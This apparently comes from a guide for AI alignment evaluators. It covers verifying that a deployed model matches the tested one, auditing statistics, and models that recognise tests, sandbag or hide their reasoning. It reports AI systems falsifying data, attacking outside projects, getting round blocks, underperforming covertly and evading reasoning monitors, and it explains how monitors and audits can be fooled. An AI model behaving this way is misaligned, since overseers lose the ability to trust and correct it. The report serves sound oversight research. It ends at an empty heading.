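From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car's wheels turned. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show how much an audit can depend on the good faith of the audited company.

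In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads. Two Volkswagens that had met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory emitted many times that limit on the road, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. Californian regulators then found that emissions were still too high, and US authorities withheld approval for the next year's diesel models. In September 2015 the company admitted what the software did.

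The researchers needed a car like the ones customers drove, a laboratory result for comparison, and a way to measure the car in use, but they did not need to read the software. The gap they found did not prove deceit, and Volkswagen offered innocent explanations for more than a year. An evaluator who finds a similar gap in an AI system should report it as a mismatch and ask for the cause. AI evaluators have a harder task in one respect, because a developer can change the model behind an online service overnight, or for only some requests.

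### What has to match

People using an AI system deal with a model and everything the developer has put around it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that customers of a closed model cannot verify which model answered, at what numerical precision, with what hidden prompt or with how much reasoning. *NANOZK* adds that a provider could return a stored reply without running the model at all. For an alignment assessment, the evaluator should record at least these parts:

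| Part | How test and use can differ | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Training continued after the test, or a cheaper model handles some requests | Hash of the weights; the same queries to both systems |
| Numerical precision | The developer stores the weights in fewer bits to save money | Written statement; comparison of token probabilities where available |
| System prompt | Customers' version has different standing instructions | Dated copy or hash of the text |
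| Tools and harness | Internal agents have passwords, network access or permissions that the test lacked | Configuration files and tool logs from real work |
| Safeguards | Filters were on in the test and off inside the company, or the reverse | Same tasks with filters on and off |
| Reasoning budget (the limit on how much a model may reason before answering) | The test allowed more or less reasoning than the product does | Fixed setting in the test plan; token counts and response times |
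| Later updates | Any of the above changed after the report | Notice of each change, followed by a new test |

Some differences are deliberate, as when an evaluator asks for a version without filters. Developers also have good reasons to change a live system quickly, such as blocking a new jailbreak, and might not want attackers to know when they changed a filter. Developers can give the evaluator a confidential list of versions and dates, and the public report can state which versions the conclusion covers.

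### Comparing the tested system with the public one

An evaluator can send the same queries through its special access and through ordinary customer accounts. The developer should not know when the customer-account queries will come or which ones they are. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a company could predict regulators' searches. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its advertising library. It repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the platform look much cleaner to the regulators than it was.

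Repeated queries help because a substitution may affect only some requests. If the developer sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, an evaluator who sends 60 queries at random times has about a 95% chance of reaching that model at least once (1 − 0.95^60). The evaluator still has to notice the substitution, and can seldom tell from a single reply which model wrote it.

An evaluator can compare the tested version with the public one most easily on common behaviour, because rare behaviour takes far more queries to measure. Suppose the tested version refuses 50% of a set of borderline requests and the public version refuses 60%. About 390 queries to each would give the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The evaluator would need roughly 23,500 tasks on each version to distinguish an unauthorised-action rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000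 with the same reliability. It therefore makes sense to compare refusals, style, token probabilities and typical errors first. A mismatch in any of these shows that the versions differ. A match is weaker evidence, since two versions can refuse the same requests and still differ in what they do with a password they come across.

The topic list of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* includes the open question of how far such testing can identify changes to prompts or filters, especially when the provider adapts to it. The public cannot query internal agents, and these may behave very differently from the product, as OpenAI's did. The evaluator therefore has to compare their test configuration with the files and logs of real internal work.

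Few evaluators could afford to rerun the full test after every update when updates come every few weeks. A short retest of 300 fresh tasks has a 95% chance of catching a model whose rate of unauthorised actions has risen to 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is still below 1 in 1,000 would take another full test.

### How many clean tasks the claim needs

The example claim was that the model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 1,000 agentic tasks, and the evaluator planned to run 3,000. The figure of 3,000 comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of no incident in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n tasks without an incident, the evaluator can put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate.

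| Tasks without an incident | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit means that a model at or above that rate would get through the test cleanly at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

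A single incident raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 tasks would then support only a rate below 1 in 630. To support the claim despite one incident, an evaluator must plan for about 4,750 tasks from the start. Adding the extra tasks only after an incident would increase the chance that a bad model passes.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tasks are independent and that the evaluator draws them at random from the kind of work the claim is about. If the evaluator makes 3,000 tasks by changing names and dates in 100 templates, it may in effect have run only 100 tasks, and the upper limit would then be about 1 in 33.

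### Drawing a sample from the developer's logs

Suppose the developer's agents completed 100,000 tasks last month and took an unauthorised action in 50 of them. The evaluator has time to read the logs of 3,000 tasks. If it draws these at random, each of the 50 logs that show an unauthorised action has a 97% chance of being left out, so the evaluator's chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. To raise this to 95%, it would have to read about 5,800 logs.

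If the developer chooses the 3,000 logs, the evaluator may find no misbehavior, because the developer has 99,950 clean logs to choose from. This could happen even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. An employee might pick logs of finished tasks because logs of crashed ones look messy, and the crashed tasks might be the ones in which the agents searched for passwords.

Finding a bad log gives the evaluator an actual case to investigate, but it does not refute the example claim. Fifty bad logs in 100,000 is 1 in 2,000, within the limit of 1 in 1,000. Reviewers also overlook some bad logs. If they recognise each one only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 3,000 falls from 78% to about 70%.

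The order of the steps matters when drawing the sample:

1. The developer lists every task in the period, with a hash of each log, and gives the list to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator draws random numbers and asks for the corresponding logs.
3. The evaluator checks each log against its hash, which would no longer match if somebody had edited the log after step 1.

These steps do not reveal logs that the developer deleted before making the list, or work that nobody logged. The evaluator can compare the total with other records, such as computing bills and the access logs of the tools the agents used. It can also draw extra logs from riskier work, such as long tasks in which the agent lacked a permission it needed. It should then give those logs less weight when estimating the overall rate, or the estimate will be too high.

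### Supplied samples that pass statistical tests

An evaluator who must accept the developer's sample might hope to detect tampering by comparing it with the full set it came from. Most of the formal research on this and other dishonest audits concerns fairness in classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. None of the studies discussed below tested whether a language model was aligned, but some of their reasoning applies to that question too.

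Lafargue and colleagues studied a company that supplies a sample of its classifier's decisions to an auditor. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions for the worse-treated group divided by the rate for the other group. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8. An authority with the full dataset can then test whether the sample is representative.

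The researchers played the dishonest company. They altered the mix of records, or the records themselves, to raise the ratio while changing the overall distribution as little as possible. They then drew 100 samples at a time from the altered data and kept the fairest-looking one that passed all seven statistical tests. They assumed that the company knew which tests the authority would use. These are four of their seven datasets:

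| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, sample of 10% | Best undetected ratio, sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in US census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

In three of the seven datasets, including the top two in the table, the company could reach 0.8 without detection even with the larger sample. Larger samples always reduced how far it could manipulate the result undetected. Lafargue and colleagues consider a large sample the most effective safeguard in practice. They also recommend that auditors combine several tests and not let the company choose the sample freely.

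The bank fraud result is the most relevant to alignment. Only about 1% of the cases in that dataset were positive, so the company had to change very few records to make the ratio look perfect. Unauthorised actions are even rarer. In the example, an honest random sample of 3,000 logs contains 1.5 bad ones on average and none at all 22% of the time. If a developer draws the sample honestly and then swaps out one or two bad logs, the result looks exactly like an honest sample that happened to contain fewer. No test of the supplied logs alone could tell the two apart, so here the evaluator has to control the sampling.

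### What a finite audit can certify

A company can also pass an audit and change its system afterwards. In 2022, Yan and Zhang introduced the idea of a manipulation-proof audit, in which the answers the auditor collects limit how unfair the system could be on questions the auditor did not ask. Later work showed that if a model is flexible enough, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random.

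Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much less fair a company can make its classifier after an audit. In their model, the auditor sees the classifier's decisions on up to B people in a known dataset. The company may then deploy any other classifier that makes the same decisions about those B people. They measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, and let s be the size of the larger group. If N is larger than B, the company can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, however well the auditor chooses the B people.

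Suppose two groups have 5,000 people each. The audited classifier approves 3,000 people in one group and 2,500 in the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. To widen the gap, the company could reject the 2,500 approved in the worse-treated group and approve the 2,000 rejected in the other, so N is 4,500. If an auditor checks 500 of these people, the company can still change the decisions for the other 4,000, which would widen the gap by 4,000/5,000, or 80 points, to 90 points. To rule out any widening, the auditor would have to check all 4,500, nearly half of the 10,000 people.

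This worst case assumes that the company has unlimited computing power and can build a classifier with any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried the same manipulation with ordinary models, the gap always grew by less than the formula gives. If the auditor also wants its sample to reflect the classifier's true fairness, it can't use all its checks on the people most open to manipulation, and the guaranteed room for manipulation generally grows.

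The exact formula does not apply to language models, which can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs and give much more than a yes or a no. The underlying point still holds: good behaviour on 3,000 known tasks does not logically restrict how a later version behaves on other tasks. Engineers may have good reasons to expect similar behaviour, such as the developer having changed only a filter, but the evaluator has to check those reasons separately. The problem is much smaller if the developer keeps the same checkpoint and can prove it.

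### Hiding which answers the auditor will read

Godinot and colleagues study the case where a company alters its answers during the audit. They first show that in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, the company needs to change only two answers to hide one percentage point of unfairness.

Their remedy, an oblivious audit, keeps the company from knowing which answers count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of questions.
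2. The company answers them all and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random subset through private information retrieval, a technique that encrypts the request so that the company can supply an answer without learning which one it supplied.

The auditor also includes a few questions whose answers it already knows, for instance because it asked the public service. The researchers call these questions canaries. If the company changes the answer to a canary, the auditor will notice. The company must now make the whole pool look fair, so it has to change more answers and is more likely to change a canary's.

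In simulations, the company tried to hide half of its unfairness. On COMPAS, a dataset about predictions of reoffending, it had to change 156 answers instead of 39 to hide unfairness by race. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset of hate speech with a small minority group and little unfairness to hide, that chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Retrieving each answer from a one-gibibyte database took only about an eighth of a second.

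An alignment evaluator could copy the procedure with a pool of 30,000 agentic tasks and secretly read the results of 3,000. But the developer would have to run all 30,000, which at two hours each and 25 at a time would take 100 days, compared with ten days for 3,000 alone. A pool of short questions is far more practical.

Canaries are also less useful for rare behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 tasks, the developer can hide this by altering 0.1% of the results, and 50 canaries would catch the change only about 5% of the time. The test also assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a canary's answer could change without any tampering. An oblivious audit hides which questions matter, but the developer still knows that the whole pool is part of an audit. It could answer every question with a better-behaved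 checkpoint, and the auditor would detect this only if that checkpoint answered the canaries differently from the public model.

### Proof from the hardware

The developer can help by proving which system is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, says that participants gave this idea considerable attention because it seemed technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor check whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated. It would also help developers detect employees or intruders who tamper with their models.

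Hardware attestation uses a chip with a protected area, the same kind of chip that could give evaluators confidential access to a model. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and any other files it has been set to measure, such as the model's weights. It signs these hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the system it tested.

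The model then runs more or less as usual, so attestation requires much less extra computing than a cryptographic proof of each answer. It mainly requires suitable hardware and the work of preparing software that outsiders can identify from its hash. Developers may want the hardware anyway, since Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the approach as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

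Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues point out. It also requires the chip to be secure against someone with physical access, which the developer usually has. Attestation covers only what the hardware measures, so if the system prompt or the filters come from another server, their hashes will be missing unless that server attests to them too. A signed statement about one machine also doesn't show that a customer's request went to that machine, unless the connection is tied to the attestation.

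### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a model to produce an answer) does not rely on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. For each answer, the developer can then prove that those weights yield that answer to that prompt, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a prototype called FlashProve in November. It uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the secret data behind it.

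Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor |
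| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times the processor time, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

This is much faster than some earlier systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

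No developer would accept a 72-fold overhead on every request, but an evaluator can collect ordinary answers and then choose a few at random for the developer to prove. If the developer used another model for 5% of the answers, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer the developer can't prove. The 60 proofs would take up about 1.1 GB, and the evaluator could check them one after another in 17 minutes. Proving 1 in every 1,000 requests would raise a developer's computing bill by roughly 7%.

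However, FlashProve cannot yet do this for a commercial service. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledged several restrictions. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while an agent's two-hour task can run to hundreds of thousands. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and a fixed rule for selecting words, while commercial services typically use floating-point numbers (a computer's approximation of decimals) and some randomness.

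Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the tokens preferred by the whole-number version, and none matched at every position. An honest developer could fail an exact check because of this difference in arithmetic, but a looser check would make it easier to pass off a similar model as the original. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its own services.

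There is also some doubt about the software. Anthropic's team wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's security. These proofs cover a slow program for checking answers but not the fast program people would normally use, although the two agreed on every test. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and code all describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

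Song claims to have removed the biggest practical restrictions. FlashProve-Next is meant to prove answers from unmodified commercial systems, with their usual arithmetic and random choice of words, while keeping the weights, hidden prompt and hidden reasoning secret. In calibration tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of genuine computation. Song is an independent researcher unconnected with Anthropic's project. Evaluators should not rely on the results until others have reproduced them.

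### What a proof of identity leaves open

A proof connects an answer to a commitment, so the evaluator also has to know that the commitment belongs to the checkpoint it tested. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers give at least one independent body commitments to every checkpoint and the software around it, during and after training. The body would not see the contents, but if a developer later swapped one checkpoint for another, the replacement would not match the original's commitment. For a single assessment, the evaluator could hold the commitment and identify it in the report.

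Even then, the proof covers only the computation it describes. A proof of the model's computation does not show that the filters were on, that the harness withheld the right permissions or that the tool results the model received were genuine. In the running example, a valid proof could establish that the tested checkpoint wrote the command that opened the database, but not whether the agent had permission to open it.

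An identity check also doesn't show that the model is aligned. A model with a hidden trigger, or one that behaves well because it recognises a test, has the same weights during the test and afterwards, so it would pass every identity check. Volkswagen's cars had the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so a hash of that software would have matched.

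## Testing a model whose warning signs may have been suppressed

An evaluator can test the right model on a fair sample of tasks and still get a misleading result. The model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary work. It may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Its training may also have removed the visible sign of a bad behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

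The agent that finds a stray password might leave it alone because it suspects that the evaluator planted it. It might fail a hacking test on purpose so that nobody thinks it can open the database. Or it might open the database without writing in its chain of thought that it lacks permission.

### How recognised tests distort the result

Suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 tasks and records 20 unauthorised actions. That rate, 0.2%, is twice the example claim's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 80% of the tasks as tests and behaved well in all of those, the 20 incidents came from the other 2,000 tasks, a rate of 1%. People whose work looks nothing like a test would face that higher rate, ten times the limit.

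A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the tests. Three thousand tasks without an incident normally put a 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the incident rate. But if the model recognised 80% of those tasks as tests, only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

| Share of tasks recognised | Informative tasks out of 3,000 | 95% upper limit after a clean result | Clean tasks needed to support the claim |
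|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 1 in 200 | 15,000 |
| 95% | 150 | 1 in 50 | 60,000 |

These figures make the worst-case assumption that the model never misbehaves once it recognises a test. In the o3 experiment described earlier, which Apollo Research ran with OpenAI in September 2025, inserting remarks about being tested cut covert actions by about a quarter. If recognising a test cut misbehaviour by only that much, a measured rate of 0.2% would imply a rate of about 0.25% in ordinary work, not 1%. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

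The o3 study remains the clearest evidence that recognition affects behaviour, because the researchers edited the remarks instead of only comparing runs that happened to contain them with runs that didn't. But the study covers one model from 2025 in staged scenarios, and it concerns only what the model wrote down.

### How often models recognise tests

The most detailed recent figures concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had once given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI replayed each conversation up to the final turn, let each model take that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then checked for misbehaviour. Apollo Research separately tested a near-final version of Astra in six staged environments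 designed to reveal deception and sabotage.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's staged environments, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's staged environments, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
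| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's staged environments, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Astra expressed suspicion at least four times as often in the staged environments as in the replayed work. This is a good reason to test on real tasks, though the two organisations may have counted such remarks differently.

Apollo saw very little misbehaviour from Astra. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates like these were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo could read the chain of thought on only two of those days.

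OpenAI's replayed tasks make test recognition a less likely explanation for Astra's improvement. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model had written about being tested, Astra received 57% fewer flags than Sol. However, models may recognise a test without writing about it.

Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, so it may have attacked only because it believed no real target existed. UK AISI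 was still investigating this. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. An evaluator should not dismiss a bad result just because the model suspected a test.

### What models recognise without writing it down

Anthropic has searched its models' activations for signs that they recognize a test without writing that they do. It reported more written test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the model had significant awareness of being evaluated or graded and did not always put it into words. Its awareness of a grader grew during training and was lower in deployment settings. Training tasks have a grader and most real work doesn't, so a model could learn this difference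 without any plan to deceive.

Estimates of unwritten awareness depend heavily on the method. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate given earlier was 6.5%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of second-hand notes on Anthropic's findings, reports about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Apollo reports that another Anthropic technique, which translates activations into text, found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about it. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closest to the truth, so an evaluator who corrects a result for test recognition should try several values.

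Anthropic has also steered models away from recognising tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might help the model spot suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with a real one and refuse that too. If the second explanation is right, steering weakens a useful defence and makes the model look worse than it is.

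### Deliberate underperformance

Alignment assessments often rely on tests of ability. For instance, a developer may argue that its model could not evade the company's monitors even if it tried. That argument is worthless if the model failed the relevant test on purpose.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well investigators can detect models that deliberately perform below their ability. UK AISI ran the study with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a hidden trigger was present. The other three did not, but the team gave two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms. A second team, which did not know which models underperformed, had 160 person-hours to investigate. It then had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct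 examples of a test.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking tasks | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | False alarm | Cleared |
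| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | False alarm | False alarm |

The investigators judged one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second, so tossing a coin would have done better on average. In the first round, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. They caught one of the two underperforming models in each round, but also accused all three innocent models in the first round and two of them in the second. Five of their seven accusations were therefore wrong, although five models are far too few for a reliable estimate of the error rate.

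Reading transcripts and trying different prompts failed largely because the guilty models made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. Probes trained to detect deception did better, correctly flagging one of the guilty models on many tests. But the double negatives also set them off, and the investigators did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer from the test itself. This restored the full performance of both models that were holding back, but it also raised the scores of some that were not, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The investigators ran out of time before they could try the method on the hacking tasks or on Yew. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have led them to identify Oak as holding back and to clear Yew. Training on correct answers to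 a different test did not work.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance before measuring a dangerous ability, whether or not they can prove it exists. They warn that their artificial models may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal. But real cases might be easier to spot, because a model's plan to underperform may appear in its reasoning.

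This remedy does not work for a test of what a model will choose to do. An evaluator can show a model one correct solution to a hacking task and see whether its score jumps. But showing it one example of either using the password or leaving it alone may simply teach the model to do the same.

AuditBench, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, reported better hit rates, of up to 58%. But every model in it had a planted behaviour and the investigator could make ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour. The UK AISI game suggests that avoiding such false positives is much of the difficulty.

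### Astra's reasoning shows less

Deliberate underperformance is easier to catch if the model writes down what it is doing, and OpenAI found that Astra does so less than Sol. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour. To measure it, OpenAI gave Astra a task and had a second model answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

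Monitors that read Astra's chain of thought did worse than they had with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained on tests of destructive actions and on one set of health questions. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though in one test this was because Astra hid its violation less skilfully.

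Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning unusually well. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In UK AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. A model with this much control could keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning.

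Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. UK AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. Sol reached the same rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could evade monitoring. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. When nobody mentioned monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being watched, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

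Monitoring a model's actions helps less with underperformance, since a deliberate mistake looks much like an honest one. When told to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both fell from 84.8% correct to 68.9%. When they were also told to hide this, Sol's reasoning still revealed it nearly every time, while the monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

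That result is a reason to be cautious about similar reassurances from other developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use surfaced no sandbagging. Anthropic's monitors may be better at detecting sandbagging than OpenAI's, but an evaluator would want to know how many planted cases they catch before treating the absence of alarms as evidence.

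OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's case for releasing Astra anyway. The worrying findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes long thought should still leave traces. The company acknowledged that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

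The comparison with Sol also depends on how well the monitor worked, because the 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol came from a monitor that drew on the models' reasoning. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the true number would be about 91 or 92 for each, with no improvement. Nothing suggests that the monitor's performance fell that much, and Astra's actions were if anything easier to read. But OpenAI would need to plant known cases in the replayed tasks to rule it out.

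Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. An experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 supports his concern. A METR researcher working inside the company played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

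METR concluded that monitoring reasoning was likely to work because the most advanced models at the time needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. Astra came out several months later and can do considerably more without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators should measure this again for each new model before relying on METR's conclusion.

### Why training against a signal spoils it

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's chain of thought. Astra's control over its reasoning still increased during training, along with its ability to work without reasoning, and OpenAI does not yet know why. A signal can therefore weaken even when a developer is careful not to train against it, and training against it creates an additional problem for the evaluator.

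Suppose a model takes 100 unauthorised actions in a month, and a monitor catches 90 of them because the model mentions its lack of permission. The developer trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, and the next month there are only 9 flags. There are two very different ways to get this number:

| | Unauthorised actions | Share the monitor catches | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90% | 90 |
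| After training, behaviour improved | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| After training, only the sign disappeared | 100 | 9% | 9 |

An evaluator cannot distinguish the two outcomes from the flags alone, because training rewarded the model for reducing flags either way. The evaluator needs another record of the same actions that played no part in training, such as the database's access log.

In experiments, training has removed the visible warning sign and left the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues note earlier work in which training also defeated detectors that read a model's activations. They barred the team that built their models from training against such detectors, to represent a developer that keeps its internal measurements out of training. Apollo likewise warns that safety training can suppress the expression of a misaligned goal while something like the goal persists inside the model.

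Choosing between checkpoints by their scores on a measure also weakens the measure, though usually less than training on it does. A developer that picks the best of eight checkpoints has only eight chances to find one that scores well through luck or by hiding its behaviour, while training adjusts the model many thousands of times toward a better score.

Developers still have good reasons to train on failures they know about. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly have left the next model's tendency to attack outside systems in place just to keep a test informative. Training on known failures may also improve behaviour in situations nobody foresaw, as developers hope. But once a developer has trained on a failure, assessors can no longer infer much about the rest of the model's behaviour from the absence of that failure.

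OpenAI tried to get both benefits with Astra. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training, and then used other situations to test whether the lesson had carried over:

- In one test, a second model has just blocked a risky command. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.
- In another, the model meets a barrier such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
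- In a third, the model faces extremely hard hacking problems, with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra. It developed the third after the Hugging Face incident and says it built no training tasks to match that test. OpenAI added these details to the system card on 9 September, six days after publication. Without them, readers could not have judged how much the absence of observed failures showed. OpenAI also added a warning that zero observed failures does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction.

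These tests are much better evidence than rerunning the training tasks would be. Their main weakness is that the same company designed the training and the tests, and its staff may have had the same kinds of failure in mind for both. UK AISI's supply-chain test, which also drew on recent incidents, found misbehaviour in 12% of runs, whereas OpenAI's forbidden-target test had found none.

### What the evaluator should do

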